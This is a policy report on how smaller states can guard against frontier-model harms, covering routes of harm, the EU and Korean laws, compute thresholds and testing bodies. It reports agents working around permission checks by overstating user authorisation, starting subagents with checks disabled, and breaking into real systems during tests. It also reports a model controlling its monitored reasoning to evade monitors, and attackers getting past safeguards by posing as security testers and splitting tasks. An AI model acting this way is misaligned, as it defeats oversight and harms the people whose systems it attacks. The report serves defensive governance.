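# Safeguards smaller states can build against harm from frontier AI models

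## How harm from frontier models reaches a state that builds none

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, but people use them almost everywhere, including criminals and intelligence services. A government that hosts none of these companies has no laboratory to inspect or head office to summon, yet it must answer to its citizens when someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Its options depend a good deal on how the harm arrives.

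### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A 2025 Californian law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Based on estimates of their compute, the threshold excludes Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, though both companies train and release general-purpose models.

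Few states can afford to build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a state that matched the leaders' spending today would need to spend four to twelve times as much in two years to keep up. They also report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Those two, the United States and China, are the producer states.

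Users reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The developer can monitor how people use the model, refuse requests, ban accounts and switch the model off, as Anthropic did worldwide with two models in June 2026 after a US export directive. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Those with enough computing power can run it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

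Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer builds into its service. They limit how an ability can be used but do not remove it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while Mythos has looser ones and is open to organisations that pass a check. Anthropic decides how strict the safeguards are, and no foreign health ministry had a say when it launched an earlier version with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company was this cautious because a skilled, malicious user can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

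### Which states this concerns

Here, a smaller state is any state without a frontier developer, whatever its population. Korea (about 52 million people), Australia (about 27 million), New Zealand (just over 5 million) and Estonia (under 1.5 million) all qualify. They depend on other states' trade and foreign policy for chips, model weights and access to services, as Anton Leicht argued in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025).

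Their positions differ in most other respects. A developer that withdrew from Korea would give up a large and rich market, but withdrawing from New Zealand would cost it very little, so New Zealand's demands carry less weight. Estonia has an even smaller market, but it belongs to the European Union, whose AI law applies there directly and covers a market of about 450 million people. Size also affects staffing. Korea, Australia, Canada and Singapore each have a public institute concerned with AI safety or testing. A country of a few million would have to recruit testers from the same few hundred specialists that its banks, universities and cyber agency want to hire. Evidence from middle-sized states may therefore not apply to the smallest ones.

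### Four routes and four points of action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by their nature, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets. A government that builds no models will find it more useful to sort the first two groups by the path the harm takes. Someone inside the country may misuse a service, or someone abroad may use a model against the country's systems. An AI agent may exceed its instructions, in ordinary use or while its developer is testing it. Anyone may run a model whose weights are open.

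A state can try to intervene at four points: before a model's release, when the model enters the state's market, while people are using it, and where the harm occurs. The table plots each route of harm against these points. Agents take two rows because a government is in quite a different position with an agent working in a local bank than with one being tested in California.

| Route | Before release | On entry to the market | During use | Where the harm lands |
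|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service misused inside the country | Only through a duty or agreement that reaches the foreign developer | Yes | Partly: local firms and users are within reach, but the developer holds the records | Yes |
| Model used from abroad against the country's systems | Only if a duty changes the model for all its users worldwide | No | No: only the developer can see the attack being prepared | Yes |
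| Agent exceeds its instructions in use in the country | Only through a duty or agreement that reaches the foreign developer | Yes | Yes, through the organisations that deploy it | Yes |
| Agent exceeds its instructions in a test abroad | No | No | No | Yes |
| Open weights that anyone can run | Only by influencing the developer or its government | Weakly: hosting firms, but not private downloads | Weakly | Yes |

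Only the last column is the same in every row. A state can harden a hospital's network without consent from anyone abroad, but this is the last point at which it can act, and the most expensive one if the hardening fails.

### Misuse inside the country

Some of these harms are existing crimes committed with a new tool. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear wherever the model is available. The police can pursue the person who made the image but cannot change the model.

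The gravest risk is that a model could help someone develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for research that could have supported such weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Gounder stresses that the company blocked these users voluntarily and that no law required it to. A government elsewhere would learn of a similar case on its own soil only if the company chose to report it or was obliged to by a rule or agreement.

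It is harder to establish how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. The largest public experiment, from the summer of 2025, is already dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use those resources plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no protocol. The tasks were harmless in themselves but modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether a participant could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

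Few participants in either group succeeded: four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. With so few successes the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. That analysis, which they added after the fact, gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of participants with models than without reached the step. Participants with models were held back partly by the models, which often produced wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

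Both the models and their makers' ratings of them have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, gives the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

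The trial and these ratings measure different things. Hong and colleagues counted what beginners managed at a laboratory bench, while a rating is a developer's judgement of its own product, based on many tests and leaning towards caution. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside look at the public evidence, notes that the September judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Its reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than May 2026. A prudent government would take the trial as a sign that laboratory skill was still a real obstacle in 2025, and the ratings as a reason not to count on that obstacle for long. It does keep one advantage, because laboratories, reagents and suppliers of made-to-order DNA are physical, and its own inspectors oversee those inside its borders.

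### Attack from abroad

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of the second route. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. The group had about thirty targets in several countries, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

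The operators got past the model's safeguards by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked innocent on its own. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

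Some security specialists doubt that estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, and only Anthropic holds the records behind it. Anthropic also reports that most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, and that the model often overstated its findings or supplied passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

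The exact share matters less to a defender than the price of an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which ran public models against a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. None had finished the exercise by March 2026. In tests that British and American government evaluators published that July, the strongest closed models, with safeguards off, completed a 32-step simulated intrusion six or seven times in ten.

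Sound basic security now looks like the minimum defence against AI-enabled attacks, though a year earlier it might have seemed sufficient. Woodward and Rogoyski find some reassurance in the fact that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. They argue that AI does not yet help attackers break into systems with sound basic security. That was a fair reading of the known attacks, but it soon became outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly, and a criminal cannot simply rent that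 ability.

No law that New Zealand or Estonia could have passed on the domestic sale of AI services would have affected the 2025 campaign, because the attackers lived elsewhere and were customers of an American company, Anthropic. Only Anthropic could see the preparation. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations "as appropriate", at its own discretion. A targeted country's government had only the defences it had already built and possibly a warning.

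### Agents that exceed their instructions

The third route can cause harm that nobody intends. An agent receives a task, meets an obstacle and gets around it in a way its user never authorised. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. More rarely, the model started subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. Such events occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and they served the user's task rather than a separate goal. At that rate, a million completions could include up to a hundred such events, and a national tax office that used agents to handle its correspondence would reach a million completions fairly soon.

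A smaller state has more control over this route than over the others. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that much near-term cyber risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. A ministry decides which databases its AI agents may open, and a bank supervisor can ask banks what theirs may open. Neither body can rely entirely on the developer's monitoring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests.

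Models can also cause harm while they are being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Two developers made similar disclosures, including OpenAI, whose models had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model under test may not be on sale anywhere, in which case rules on market entry would not apply to it. The affected country's first sign of a problem may be an unexplained intrusion.

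Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts of models "going rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. They are right that people were responsible, but that does little to help a third country, which has no authority over either the people running the test or the model.

### Open weights

In the first three routes, a developer can usually notice the harm and stop it. Once a model's weights are public, others can run it without the developer's involvement. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, promised to publish the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, when it announced the model in July 2026. Few individuals own hardware that could run it, but many companies, universities and criminal groups can afford to rent such hardware.

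The July tests by the British and American evaluators, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, also covered this model. The evaluators gave it 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software and asked it to develop working attacks. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. In the 32-step simulated intrusion, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

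Kimi K3 is clearly behind last summer's frontier models by those numbers. But the comparison understates how well it competes in practice, because the evaluators had disabled the closed models' safeguards, which would be on for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A success rate of one in ten is still a concern when an attacker can run the model a hundred times and nobody can cut off access.

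A government can still regulate the cloud companies and websites that host a downloadable model for users in its market, and it can decide which models its own agencies run. These measures don't cover private downloads, or copies run on rented machines in a third country and used against the state's systems.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues gives the fullest count of what governments have done. It covers nineteen jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Korea, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Brazil, plus the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They accepted only official texts and consulted outside experts on the findings for each jurisdiction. They counted an instrument if it defined general-purpose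 AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. They excluded defence and national security because so much in those areas is unpublished.

The researchers then recorded every section of each instrument that fell into one of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. This produced 101 instruments and 382 provisions, of which 85 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, with 26 and 18, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

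Even the 22 percent figure overstates how far the rules address the models themselves. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none of them puts a duty on the company that built the model. Elsewhere too, the duties fall mostly on those who deploy, buy or host AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 forbid a use and only 24 forbid an ability, and a ban on a use can be enforced only after someone has broken it.

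Schwab and colleagues coded texts and did not observe practice, which can differ from what the texts say. A Japanese expert told them that firms take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the count includes no binding provisions for Japan. The number of provisions shows where rules are dense but does not measure their strength. The researchers also chose their sample deliberately and decline to generalise from it. The sample leaves out New Zealand and Estonia, and its least populous member, Singapore, has about six million people and an unusually well-equipped civil service.

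There is disagreement over whether the tilt towards deployment is a failing. Leicht holds that states without a developer were never going to constrain frontier development through domestic law and should govern how people use the models. Schwab and colleagues answer that most of these states already do this, and decline to call it a shortfall. Governing use makes good sense for domestic misuse and for agents deployed locally, because the law can reach the deploying firm or the user. It has no similar way to reach a foreign intelligence service with a commercial account or an unknown person with a downloaded model.

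## Writing legal duties that reach a foreign developer

A legal duty on a developer can change a model for everyone who uses it, including people beyond the reach of local courts. Few states have enacted one. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions and found only two, the European Union and Korea, with a law in force that requires model developers across the economy to assess the risks of what they build. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with similar duties, but none has passed.

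### General statute or sector rules

A government can write the duty into a general AI statute or have sector regulators add AI to the rules they already enforce. Governments now rely mostly on existing authorities. Schwab and colleagues count 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI, and 113 of them existed before they took on that role. Governments created the other 31 for the purpose. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

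Financial supervisors show how older bodies can put pressure on a foreign developer. The study covers five AI documents from the financial sector, issued in the United Arab Emirates, Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel and India. None is a statute, but four of them contain 15 of the study's 55 enforceable soft-law provisions, meaning recommendations from a body that has powers to enforce them. India's adds none, because an advisory committee wrote it. Banks take such a document seriously because its author supervises them. In the Emirates, a licensed institution that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. That guidance also calls for a yearly cybersecurity review of outside AI suppliers by qualified external parties. The central bank can therefore act against a bank that buys from an uncooperative AI company in San Francisco, even though it cannot give the company orders.

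Even a very small state has a bank supervisor, which can usually issue guidance without waiting for parliament, but it cannot act outside its own sector. Of the 97 provisions in sectoral instruments, 25 apply to AI providers and only four involve examining the model itself, none of which can be enforced.

A borrowed regime also applies only when its own trigger occurs. Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant, built on a frontier model, gives a customer usable advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. No personal data has leaked, no service has failed and no suspicious payment has gone through, so the bank may not have to report the incident to anyone. A regulator can widen its trigger somewhat. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, but those suspicions must still concern financial crime.

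A general statute can cover the pathogen case and name the developer, but it takes longer and still needs detailed rules after parliament passes it. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Chile's, introduced in 2024, met opposition from universities, industry and civil society. Of the 101 instruments in the study, only six are regulations or agency rules made under a statute, and only one of those, Korea's Enforcement Decree, implements a general AI law. Without such rules, a developer may not know what its legal duty requires.

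It makes sense for a state with few legislative drafters to leave banks, hospitals and power companies to the regulators that know them, and to keep the general statute short. The state needs that statute mainly to put a duty on the company that trained the model, which a sector regulator cannot do.

### Whom the duty binds

A law can regulate an AI model or a system, meaning a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A law that regulates the model binds its developer, but one that regulates the system may bind the local firm that assembled the product. If a law refers only to "AI", the developer and the firm can each claim that the duty falls on the other. The European Union is the only jurisdiction in the study whose binding law distinguishes models from systems.

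Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust took effect on 22 January 2026. It binds "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop AI and companies that build other people's AI into their products. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that these two categories do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer". According to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (정 and 이, 2026), a guide for Korean companies, a Korean shop that connects a foreign company's language model to its customer-service chat is an operator, but a firm does not become one merely because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

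A single sentence can make such a law apply abroad. The Korean act covers conduct outside the country that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. That wording fits a service sold to Koreans from California. It fits less well when an agent under test in California breaks into a hospital's network in Seoul, because the hospital was never a user and it is open to dispute whether the break-in affected the market. A state that wants a legal claim in such cases should write "persons or computer systems in the country" rather than "users", though enforcing that claim is a separate problem.

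Most laws of this kind also exempt defence and national security. Korea's exemption covers AI developed and used solely for those purposes, and the decree defines its scope. Drafters need to consider the word "solely" carefully, because an army and a school may use the same general-purpose model.

### Which models the duty covers

Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the study that define general-purpose AI or a part of it, fifteen rely only on a verbal description of the technology or its output. The other two, the EU and Korea, also use training compute, a measurable property of the model.

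The EU's AI Act places its heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the act presumes this when its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider may rebut the presumption with substantiated arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

Korea's safety duties for large-scale AI apply only to models that reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and meet two other conditions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes these as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

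A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations is five times the EU's figure and half of Korea's. The table compares a model trained with that much compute to one trained with a tenth as much and one trained with ten times as much.

| Training compute | EU: systemic-risk duties | Korea: large-scale safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption, though the EU can still designate the model | Do not apply |
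| 5 × 10^25 | Apply unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Do not apply, whatever the model can do |
| 5 × 10^26 | Apply unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Apply only if the model also meets the other two conditions |

The two laws also use their compute thresholds differently. A developer above Europe's threshold stays in the class by default, while Korea's law can exclude a model based on its compute figure alone, before anyone considers its abilities. The middle model would still face Korea's other rules. A company that put it into a hospital product, for example, would owe the duties for "high-impact" AI, which covers listed fields such as health care, energy and hiring. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that these duties are separate from those for high-performance models, and that one system can be subject to both.

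Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations looks badly placed after Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably fewer, according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, and the figure reportedly includes the training that follows the first, text-reading stage. A reader of the post noted that the statement does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

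A state that had copied Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would have missed most of a leading developer's models within a year. The EU's threshold of 10^25 holds up better, since it can still cover models that fall well short of 10^26. Anthropic itself has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to catch more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The company deserves some credit for proposing a rule that it expects to affect it more than most rivals, though nobody outside can check the comparison.

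Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Korea put its figure in the decree, which the government can amend without a new act, and other states would do well to copy that choice. The rule should also specify that compute from every stage of training counts toward the threshold.

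Compute is harder to verify, because laboratories usually keep their figures secret from competitors, and outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's. A ministry in Wellington would have to take the developer's word or require a signed declaration. Compute is still very useful to a small administration because the developer knows the figure before release and nobody needs to test anything. It works as a first filter, provided the law has some way to catch the models that the filter misses.

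### Other ways to pick out a model

A power to designate models is the most flexible addition. A minister or regulator names a model and gives reasons, and the duties then apply to it. Schwab and colleagues record such a power in both the EU and the Korean regimes, but some Korean legislators want a stronger one. In August 2026 ten of them introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage models posing serious risks to national security or public safety. According to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, they argued that Korea's AI Basic Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper safety regime for high-risk models. The bill was one of nine to amend the act in about six weeks.

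Designation depends on knowing which models to name. It also invites lobbying and accusations of favouritism, especially when a small country singles out one American company. It helps to base each designation on published grounds, such as a developer's own rating of its model, a finding by a foreign evaluation body or an incident elsewhere.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a government worries about. A law could, for example, apply to any model that completes a certain simulated intrusion, however little compute it took to train. But most evaluation provisions in the twenty jurisdictions name a kind of test without specifying the benchmark or the failing score, and no prohibition in the study states a level of capability at which it takes effect. A state that relied on tests would also need access to the model and people able to run the tests before it knew whether its law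 applied. Test results are therefore more useful as grounds for designation than as the main rule.

Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which laboratories could use to pace their own work. It shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and can forecast how strong the model will be at that point. A law based on loss alone would miss whatever the model gains from the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve science problems and write code. The regulator would also depend on the developer for the figure, as before.

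User numbers and revenue are easier to establish from inside the country, and they make sense for harms that grow with an audience, such as deception. But they are a poor measure of danger, since a single group carried out the 2025 espionage campaign and an open-weight model running on private machines has no user count.

A small state can also adopt another authority's classification. Its statute could cover every model that the EU treats as carrying systemic risk, so the state would not need to test models or estimate their compute itself. The added burden on developers would be slight because they would already have dealt with the question in Brussels. But the state would lose some independence. If a developer successfully rebutted the classification in Brussels, its model would also be exempt in the small state, and a later EU amendment would change the state's law without a vote in its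 parliament. A sensible compromise is to presume that the statute covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, accept the EU's classification as sufficient evidence, and keep a domestic power to add or exempt models.

### Someone to answer inside the country

An order to a foreign company needs an addressee. Korea requires large foreign AI businesses without an address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative, who must respond to government inquiries and deal with safety reports. According to the International Trade Administration, any one of these thresholds is enough:

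- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A foreign company may also have to appoint a local representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the tests for total revenue and users come from Korea's privacy law, and the AI act added the test for AI revenue.

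A commentary from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, objects that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. That may be a fair criticism of the whole act, but the thresholds are low for frontier developers. Any company that can afford to train a leading model and sells access to it will pass $6.6 million in AI revenue, and The Asia Business Daily named OpenAI and Google among the companies the draft decree would cover. The act is more likely to miss a laboratory that gives away its model weights and earns almost nothing.

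The user test would need a lower threshold in a smaller country. One million people are about 2 percent of Korea's population but a fifth of New Zealand's and more than two-thirds of Estonia's. In a country of five million, a 2 percent threshold would be about 100,000 daily users. The total revenue test needs no such adjustment, because the draft decree counted the sales of the company's headquarters, which are the same whichever country applies the test.

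A representative gives a regulator someone to write to and a date from which a deadline runs. But the representative may have no access to the model or authority over engineers abroad, and so may be able to do little more than forward the regulator's letters. The law should therefore require the company to give its representative the documents that the regulator may ask for, and should treat service on the representative as service on the company.

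### Fines, orders and the Korean grace period

The highest fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, about $21,000. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the act has no criminal penalties and that companies can be fined only for ignoring an order. *Doing Business In* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers, cites Article 43(1) and lists two other grounds for a fine: failing to give users the required notice that they are dealing with AI, and failing to appoint a representative. According to Chambers, the ministry can fine a company for breaching the duties on high-impact AI only if the company does not follow a corrective order.

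Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.3 percent of AI revenue for a company with just enough of that revenue to need a representative. For a company with total revenue of 1 trillion won, it is 0.003 percent, probably less than the company would spend on lawyers to contest it. Article 101 of the EU act instead ties the maximum to size, allowing fines on model providers of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 1 trillion won, 3 percent is 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

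Korea's ministry can also order the suspension of a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley. Suspension can cost a developer far more than the fine, but it also cuts off every local customer, so a ministry will hesitate to use it for a late report or an incomplete risk plan. A fine linked to worldwide turnover would give the ministry a penalty between these two. A small state should not base the fine on local turnover, which may be so low that the fine would again be trivial.

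None of Korea's penalties has been properly tested yet. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 mainly strengthened support for AI in the public sector. The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but the Korea Enterprises Federation has asked the government to extend it, arguing that companies should not face fines while detailed criteria remain unsettled. 김 (2026) reported in December, in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, that small firms and start-ups also say they are not ready. The government had not announced a decision.

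There is a case for giving small companies such a delay. The act is new, they can easily misjudge which category they are in, and much of the detail is in guidelines that Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, calls interpretive rather than legally binding. The case is weak for the handful of companies that train frontier models, which have large legal departments and had a year's notice before the act took effect. A state drafting a law now could give local start-ups a grace period and start frontier developers' duties at once.

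### What EU members inherit, and what Switzerland borrows

Estonia did not have to make any of these choices because the AI Act applies there directly, with its threshold, duties on model providers and fines. The European AI Office in Brussels supervises the models, so Estonia does not need to find its own specialists for that work. France and Germany, though much larger, also have no binding general-purpose AI duties beyond those in EU law. The EU's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and penalise breaches began in August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*), so they too have only a short record.

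Estonia gives up some control in return. If the AI Office is slow or backs down, Estonia cannot simply take over. Anton Leicht, who also has doubts about regulating frontier development from outside, considers EU enforcement against these developers politically fragile and notes the repeated delays in implementing the act.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, added to those delays. According to 정 and 이, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, but the main transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. It also made some providers report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, which relieves small national authorities of a task but also deprives them of an early source of information.

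Third, the Omnibus removed the European Commission's power to give general validity to a code such as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how developers should manage systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the code binds only the companies that sign it. Companies that do not sign must still meet the statutory duties, but they have more room to argue about what compliance means because there is no harmonised technical standard for these models yet.

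Switzerland has no binding rules of its own on general-purpose AI. The expert review in Schwab and colleagues' study attributes this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. The reasoning is that a developer that has made its model safer for the EU, which has about fifty times as many people as Switzerland, has little commercial reason to train a less safe one for the Swiss.

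Whether that holds depends on what the EU makes developers change. Christoph (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers. Data protection was different because companies had to rebuild their systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker version. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) expects the code's safety measures to become a worldwide baseline for its signatories, because the measures apply to the model and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

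Only some of the duties the EU places on AI developers are likely to protect people in other countries. If developers train a model to refuse to help with a weapon, the version used in Switzerland will probably refuse too. But Swiss authorities won't receive the risk assessment a developer files with the EU's AI Office, or gain the right to question the developer about it. Switzerland and New Zealand could each obtain both with a short law requiring developers to give their authorities the same documents they give the AI Office.

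## Building a body that can test models

A regulator can decide much more easily whether to believe a developer's risk assessment if it has staff who have tested models themselves. An evaluation body is a public institute that employs such people. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which says that it has more than a hundred technical staff and that it tests leading models before their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work on a much smaller budget.

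### Choosing the dangers

AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, how much they know about hazardous chemistry and biology, and how well they could act alone, for example by copying themselves to other computers. It grades its cyber tasks by the sort of person who could normally do them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one set of 70 tasks, ranging from 18 that a technical person without security training could solve to eight that need ten or more years' experience. Ministers will find it easier to act on this kind of grading, which can compare a model to a junior security analyst, than on a percentage.

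A smaller state cannot cover the whole list. Biology is the hardest part, because good tests draw on weapons expertise that governments keep secret. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects even CAISI to develop such tests with the US departments of energy and homeland security. New Zealand has no weapons laboratories comparable to those in the US.

A small body adds most by testing what nobody abroad will test for it. It could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Estonian, or how far an agent gets in a replica of the software that runs the national grid. The second question has become pressing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models tested, from early 2026, completed on average fewer than one and a half of the seven steps in AISI's simulated attack on an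 industrial control system. By May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, Claude Mythos had reportedly completed an AISI industrial simulation in about three of ten attempts.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests as a customer, within the provider's usage limits | What an ordinary user can obtain today. After a failure, they cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked it |
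| Service with model safeguards switched off | Send the same requests with filters disabled, or to a version without refusal training | Roughly what someone who gets round the safeguards could do |
| Pre-release model | Either of the above, before the public has the model | The same, but early enough for the developer to change or delay the release |
| Weights | Retrain the model, examine its internal workings and run it offline | The best available estimate of the most the model can do, including after someone has altered it |

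Access to a model before its release can still be limited. If the developer leaves every filter on, testers will learn little about the model's underlying abilities.

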